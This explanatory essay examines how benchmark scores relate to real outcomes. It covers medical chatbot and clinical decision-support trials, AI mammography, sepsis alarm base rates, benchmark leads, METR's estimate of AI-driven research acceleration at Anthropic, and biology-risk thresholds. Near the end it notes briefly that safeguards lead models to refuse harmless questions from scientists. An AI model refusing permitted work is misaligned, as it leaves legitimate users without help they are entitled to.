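In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case.

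Participants read a scenario as if it had happened to them, chose one of the five steps and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly gave each person GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or no chatbot. The control group, who had no chatbot, could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

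| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without a chatbot | Significantly more than with one | No significant difference |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high without a chatbot as with one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. Across all participants, about 43% of answers on the course of action were right, while random guessing would get 20% right. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

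The gap between the models alone and the people using them was much smaller for choosing what to do than the 60-point gap for naming conditions, and that choice matters more to a patient's health. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so a user who copied their answer would still have been wrong more than four times in ten. Llama 3 alone was right 48.8% of the time, which was not significantly more often than the people who used it. The scoring for conditions may also have favoured the models, because an answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was right, with no penalty for wrong ones. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list would have had an advantage.

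### Where the conversation lost information

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues checked which conditions the chatbots had mentioned in each conversation.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions each user named, on average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
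| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |

Llama 3 did best alone and Command R+ did best in conversation, but GPT-4o's users named the most relevant conditions. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the margins of error in the last two columns mostly overlap. Still, choosing a model only by its score would not have helped the people using it.

The first loss came from users leaving out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. The models tested alone didn't have this problem because they received the whole scenario as text.

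People also struggled to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users then put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Some of the advice was also wrong or inconsistent. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other lying down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended calling part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

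### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

A developer can try to predict how a chatbot will do with the public by testing it on exam questions, which is cheap, or with simulated patients, which is more realistic. Bean and colleagues tried both and compared the results with those of the human participants.

The exam test used the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the study's scenarios. The models usually passed, and for all 30 combinations of model and scenario, they scored higher on the exam than their users did at naming conditions. In several cases, the model scored above 80% and its users scored below 20%. Exam scores and user results were also largely uncorrelated, so a higher score on gallstone questions, for example, didn't mean that users would do better on the gallstone scenario.

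In the simulation, GPT-4o played the patient, reading the scenario and talking to each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so the conversation lowered their accuracy too, but they still did far better than people. Their choices also varied much less than people's did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

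On scenarios where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher at choosing what to do. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' scores had no relationship to real people's. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios, and a better simulation might predict real people's results more accurately. Still, the result shows that a test can resemble the real task, with a back-and-forth conversation and a patient who lacks medical training, and yet predict little about how people will do on it.

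The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance and leave open whether newer models' higher exam scores will help real users. A model that asks better questions might draw out much of what people omitted. The participants also weren't ill and received £2.25 for taking part. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse.

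The scenarios and data are public, so other researchers can repeat the study with current models. But they would need new scenarios to test the models alone, because the old ones may now be in the training data. That could make the gap between models and users look larger than it is.

### A tool that checks the clinician's notes

Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will use AI well. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite, radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer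 must read a red warning before continuing but can ignore the advice.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She believes she would have missed the sound on any other day and credits the AI tool with helping her. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The infant's parents didn't have to know what to tell a chatbot, because a trained person had examined the child and written down the findings.

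*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. 108 doctors then judged the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Based on the reported figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. By the panel's standard, about half the patients still got a treatment plan with a significant error.

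The tool brought much less benefit when Penda only switched it on. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance, and clinicians left red warnings unresolved about as often as colleagues who never saw them. Penda then fixed the software's slow responses, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, half the rate among clinicians who didn't see the warnings. Clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

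However, the panel judged written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't record the answer could look careless to the panel, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. This problem seems most likely in history-taking, where errors fell the most, by 32%. The panel's doctors also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, with a chance-corrected agreement between 0.22 and 0.29.

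When GPT-4.1 graded the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% rather than 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, because clinicians had been revising their notes to pass one OpenAI model's checks and another OpenAI model was now grading them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers work for Penda.

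### Did the patients get better?

In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference isn't statistically significant, and around 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of good care. Patients who had received drugs that the panel considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think that whether patients seek care elsewhere depends on whether they feel they got the medicine they needed, even if it was unnecessary.

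A second trial at Penda, published in June 2026, had more complete follow-up data, losing touch with only 90 patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers who didn't know the patient's group called on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases.

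Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, but neither result was statistically significant.

The two can differ in direction because the groups drew patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic for reasons unrelated to AI, the unadjusted rates make the tool look worse than it is.

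The quality of the notes improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the tool brought no clear improvement in patients' health over two weeks.

Clinicians often didn't take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their decision justified in only 28%. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody received extra incentives to use the tool. Users in the Oxford study also received useful advice that they didn't use.

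Most patients in primary care recover whether or not their treatment was ideal. When only 2% get worse or fail to improve, even a large reduction in errors can prevent only a few bad outcomes. Better diagnosis of diabetes or high blood pressure may also take years to improve patients' health.

Or the tool may help, but the trial was too small to show it. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer (14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group). Detecting a modest change in them would take more than 100,000 patients. The language model cost about four cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify the cost. An exploratory analysis found that spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents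 per patient.

### AI-supported mammography

The strongest evidence that AI helps with diagnosis comes from tasks in which software marks suspicious spots in images, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. One of the largest trials is MASAI, in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial's AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk.

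*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. Their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the increase was smaller, from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have done harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, the ones that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. This measure is closer to what patients care about. In the trial of 105,934 women, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 in the control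 group.

The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than two radiologists, and it succeeded, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The result is still valuable because using AI takes much less of the radiologists' time.

Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. The European position paper considers the extra detections a genuine benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but confirming it would require survival data.

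Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening, divided by those plus the interval cancers:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{found at screening}}{\text{found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}.$$

Extra detections raise sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 6.4 detections per 1,000 and interval cancers unchanged at 1.76, sensitivity would have been 78%. About two-thirds of the rise is therefore not independent evidence that women avoided a missed cancer.

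A newer version of an AI model doesn't necessarily detect more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one program on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, the two versions' figures were nearly the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

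### One true alarm in eight

Hospitals had learned about such gaps before chatbots. Epic, an American maker of patient-record software, sold a widely used model that raised an alarm when a patient seemed likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal validation, but *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that it missed 67% of sepsis cases in an external test in 2021.

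This is an example of distribution shift. A hospital may use a model trained on other hospitals' records when its own patients are older or sicker, its staff order tests at different times, or its doctors define sepsis differently. No one can tell from the error rates alone which of these differences made the model less accurate at a particular hospital, so a hospital that buys the model can't assume its own results will be better.

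The 2021 test put the model's sensitivity at 33%, meaning that it flagged a third of the patients with sepsis. Its specificity was 83%, meaning that it correctly stayed silent for 83% of those without sepsis. About 7% of patients had the condition. For every 1,000 patients, the results look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
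| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alarms are true, or about one in eight. These figures show that 18% is the share of patients with any alarm, true or false, although Mondal and Bhardwaj give it as the share with incorrect alarms. Of the 819 patients without an alarm, 47 (5.7%) have sepsis, which is only slightly below the 7% rate among all patients.

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common the condition is. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $p$ the share of patients with the condition, it is

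$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

The same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would therefore look very different on different groups of patients.

| Patients with sepsis | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 7% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% |

If a developer tested a sepsis model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, which is a convenient way to build a benchmark, two in three of its alarms would be true. On a ward where 7% of patients have sepsis, the same model would give nurses seven false alarms for every true one.

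Even if the model caught twice as many of the sick patients, raising its sensitivity to 66%, more than three-quarters of its alarms would still be false. If its specificity rose to 95% instead, two-thirds would be false. In MASAI, less than 1% of the women had breast cancer, but because specificity was 98.5%, about three in ten of the women whom radiologists called back had it.

False alarms also affect how staff respond to real ones. While developing AI Consult, Penda found that clinicians may start to ignore warnings when the threshold is too low, and made the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. A more lenient threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and a hospital has to decide which error harms its patients more.

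A hospital can measure both kinds of error before it relies on an alarm. Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians in its comparison group and recorded the warnings they would have seen. A hospital could do the same with a sepsis model for a few months, then check how many of the flagged patients had sepsis. It should also count how many the staff had already begun to treat, because an alarm for a patient already on antibiotics adds little.

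## Companies and countries: what a benchmark lead is worth

A hospital benefits from a better diagnostic tool even if every other hospital buys the same one. A company or country that wants a strategic advantage needs something its rivals lack, so a benchmark gain that they soon match gives it little advantage. People often use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to see who is ahead. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

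### How long a lead lasts

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times, and the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. A firm that can wait four months can therefore download a model about as capable as today's best, and by then the lead will typically have changed hands at least twice. Measurement error probably caused some of the 17 changes, since a tiny difference between two strong models can reverse their order.

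Public scores also leave out unreleased models. The Indian Express reported that between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. A company's real lead may be longer than its public one, or shorter if a rival has a better unreleased model.

New methods can spread as quickly as new models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different growth curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight one in January 2025. When a method speeds up the whole field, it does little to improve the relative position of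 the company that introduced it.

A developer's own scores may make its models look closer to the leader's than they are. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, therefore runs its own tests of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's best model trailed on almost all of them, most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. These models are too old to show how large the gap is now. The Center also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, so trailing on benchmarks had not kept people from using them.

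### Revenue and rank

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing by a factor of three to four a year and Anthropic's by about ten. Those rates differ far more than one would expect if benchmark rank decided who won customers, since the two companies keep overtaking each other on benchmarks. A company with a tenth of its rival's revenue would catch up in just over two years if its revenue grew tenfold a year and the rival's grew by a factor of 3.5.

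Such growth may still require being near the frontier, even if it doesn't require being first. Meta's brief second place on Chatbot Arena with Llama 4 brought it no visible lasting advantage, but a company whose models fell two years behind would probably lose most of its customers. Todd also argues that competition from open-source models tends to push prices below what AI is worth to its users. Some of the benefit of a better model then goes to customers, including those in rival countries.

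The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that Todd covers. The 2026 rate assumes that a few months' growth will continue for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in early November 2026, so outsiders couldn't check these figures against published, audited accounts. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, which would require it to publish such accounts.

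### Diffusion and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains power from a major technology mainly by spreading it through its economy rather than by inventing it first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he contrasts this with the common view that power goes to whichever country dominates the newest industries. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine-based manufacturing across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where businesses adopted computers more widely. In Ding's account, the decisive asset is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs.

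Recent data support Ding's premise that having a technology differs from using it well. Chen and Stratton's 718 software firms could all buy similar coding agents, but the extra code the agents produced did not lead to a significant rise in finished work. Use also varies widely within a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median had risen by 62% in a month and the 90th percentile by 105%, so the gap was widening between colleagues who had the same models.

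However, these figures measure spending on agents rather than output, so they don't show that diffusion brings national power. A direct test would compare productivity over many years in countries with similar models but different rates of adoption. Ding's theory also rests on a few historical cases, all involving technologies that took decades to spread. Software needs no new factories, so a country that is slow to adopt AI could catch up faster than one that was slow to adopt machine tools.

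There is little public evidence on whether a benchmark lead brings military advantage. Companies mostly publish scores for coding, mathematics and office work. An army would need to know whether a system works when an enemy jams its communications or feeds it false data, how soon ordinary units can use it, and whether commanders know when to distrust it. Armed forces seldom publish such results. The belief that a benchmark lead brings military power therefore depends mostly on general arguments about technology.

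### How a small lead could grow

The technologies in Ding's examples did little to help invent their own successors, but AI may be different. AI models now write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. A company with slightly better models can develop that next generation slightly faster, which then gives it a better research tool. It can also keep its best model to itself for months, so rivals can't buy the same help. Peter Wildeford, quoted by the blogger thezvi, adds that AI companies run their models with vastly more computing power than the public does, and so get more out of the same model. If this feedback is strong, a lead of a few months at the right time could become impossible to close, and the seven-week leads of the past would be a poor guide.

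Suppose the frontier rises by 15 index points a year and a follower is four months behind. The gap is then

$$15 \times \tfrac{4}{12} = 5 \text{ points}.$$

If only the leader's rate doubles, to 30 points a year, the gap grows by 15 points every year. After one year the gap is 20 points, and the follower, still improving at its old rate, needs another 16 months to reach the level the leader already has.

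| What happens to the two rates | Gap now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both double at once | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leader's doubles, follower's doubles four months later | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the leader's rises, by a factor of 1.3 | 5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| Only the leader's doubles | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| Only the leader's triples | 5 | 35 | 65 |

A follower that speeds up four months after the leader stays four months behind, but the gap is now 10 points instead of 5. At 60 points a year, it would be 20. A constant delay can therefore become a growing difference in ability if progress keeps accelerating. But the gap reaches 35 points in two years only if the leader doubles its speed and the follower fails to copy the speed-up for the whole period. Whether a lead keeps growing depends as much on how fast rivals can copy a speed-up as on how large the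 speed-up is.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and involved some fifteen interviews and access to internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

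METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

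That ratio depends heavily on how METR calculates it. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A low starting rate can raise the ratio considerably. If Anthropic now gained 28 points a year, the ratio would be 1.9 with an earlier rate of 15 points a year, but only 1.4 with an earlier rate of 20.

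Whether unreleased models are included also matters. Anthropic had previously reported a factor of 1.7, and METR got a higher one because it included newer models. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, AI would be responsible for about 12 of the extra 15 points. METR gave very little weight to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. It says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

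Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. If he is right, part of Anthropic's advantage depends on rivals not knowing how the speed-up works.

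METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, the company's public risk report said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. That is almost 2, but "not yet by a factor of 2" could equally describe a speed-up of 1.2. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning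 threshold.

The index may exaggerate the acceleration because its tasks have answers that are easy to verify, and AI companies can train models on such tasks more easily than on work that requires judgement. But METR also saw signs that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

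### What eight times as much code implies

Another estimate starts from researchers' output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this would mean for research, but stressed that others at METR disagree with him.

Kwa's simplest model assumes that research output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $q_n$ and the amount of everything else $q_o$, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

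$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If researchers write eight times as much code and everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. For example, if code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free much of their time for everything else.

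When researchers become more productive, the whole company speeds up by a smaller factor, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up raised to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same. The last column of the table shows the result for each of Kwa's cases.

| Assumption about the new code | Researchers' output | Overall research speed |
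|---|---|---|
| As useful as the old code | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI helps more with unimportant code | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, and AI's code is 1.83 times as long for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

The factor of 1.83 comes from METR's 2025 trial and is very uncertain, ranging from 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, since most of the rise came after AI was already writing most of the code. Kwa's best guess for researchers' output is about 2.5 times. Earlier in 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was going about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI.

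All the figures in the table assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the first case would give an overall speed-up of 1.9, the same as METR's estimate from the index. The match could easily be a coincidence, because Kwa picked 1.3 only as an illustration.

The more serious doubt is whether the extra code is worth writing, since some of it is for tools nobody would have built by hand. In METR's May survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the reported rise in the value of the work was much smaller. One reader of Kwa's note objected that teams can now test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

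Epoch AI tried to measure effort instead of lines of code by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each change to OpenAI's public Codex project. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is based on only 101 days, and the three models' estimates for a typical change differed by a factor of 2.5. Epoch treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Even by this measure, about three-quarters of the days came to less than 12 hours of work.

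### OpenAI's agents by type of task

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) give further figures for broad categories of work and for single tasks.

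| Type of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

A project that needs several kinds of work is harder to automate than any one of them. If an agent had to launch a training run, monitor it and write the code to serve the finished model, and its success on each task were independent of the others, it would complete all three only 7% of the time. A person who steps in after each failure can still save a lot of time by using the agent, which fits METR's finding that AI speeds up Anthropic mainly by assisting people.

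OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not come entirely from better models. This could make the improvement look larger than it is, if researchers have learned to assign tasks that agents do well, or smaller, if they trust agents more and assign harder work.

These success rates are much lower than benchmark results suggest. The agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably no more than about three hours. By METR's standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had a time horizon of 11.3 hours on METR's test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the gap between test tasks and real work is growing. From June to October, the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations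 of METR's chart predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail, so his argument doesn't settle whether METR is right about that company.

People still came up with most of the research ideas at OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the company's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with the Codex agent. One said their idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

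OpenAI's research staff nevertheless value the agents highly. When 101 of them were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In a separate question about computing power, the median was 30% of the team's supply. Nobody had to make the trade, so these answers are weaker evidence than real choices would be.

### Whether rivals are speeding up too

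If Anthropic doubled its pace of improvement, it would gain a growing lead only if its rivals weren't accelerating as much. iXBT reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If Anthropic had started at 14 points a year and now improved 1.9 times as fast, it would gain about 27 points a year, about 10 more than a rival gaining 16.4.

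But the three figures come from different versions of the index, cover different periods and may include different unreleased models. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, from all developers' models, also suggests that Anthropic may have started from an unusually slow rate. In that case, some of its acceleration only helped it catch up with other developers.

A company or country with more computing power could stay ahead of a rival with equally good AI researchers. In Greenblatt's formula, research speed also depends on computing power raised to the power 0.45, so a rival with half as much would progress at about 73% of the leader's speed. If the leader gained 30 points a year, the gap would widen by about 8 points a year.

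To find out whether leads have begun to compound, outsiders would need scores for each company's unreleased models on the same index, and the dates their training finished. OpenAI says AI companies should be required to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. In early November, McCandlish said Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace in the coming weeks.

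## Dangerous-capability tests: biology and cyberattack

Some benchmarks measure abilities that developers would rather their models didn't have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A high score on these tests is a warning, but scores can greatly overstate or understate how much a model would help an attacker in practice.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who can use the model. In biology, developers could for a long time rely partly on comparing models with experts, because a model that knew less than the experts seemed unlikely to add much risk. That stopped working in early 2025, when models began to outperform experts on biology benchmarks, according to a post for METR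 (2026) by a co-author of a large laboratory trial.

That year OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials of novices working with its models showed a notable benefit, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level.

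Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker than showing that it exists. A developer may still be right to add safeguards, because missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. Unneeded safeguards cost money and lead the model to refuse harmless questions from scientists, whereas a missed danger may let an attacker get the help that makes an otherwise failed plan succeed.

Suppose a false alarm costs $F$, a missed alarm costs $M$, and the model has a probability $p$ of being dangerous. If the safeguards work perfectly, adding them is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$, which means

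$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

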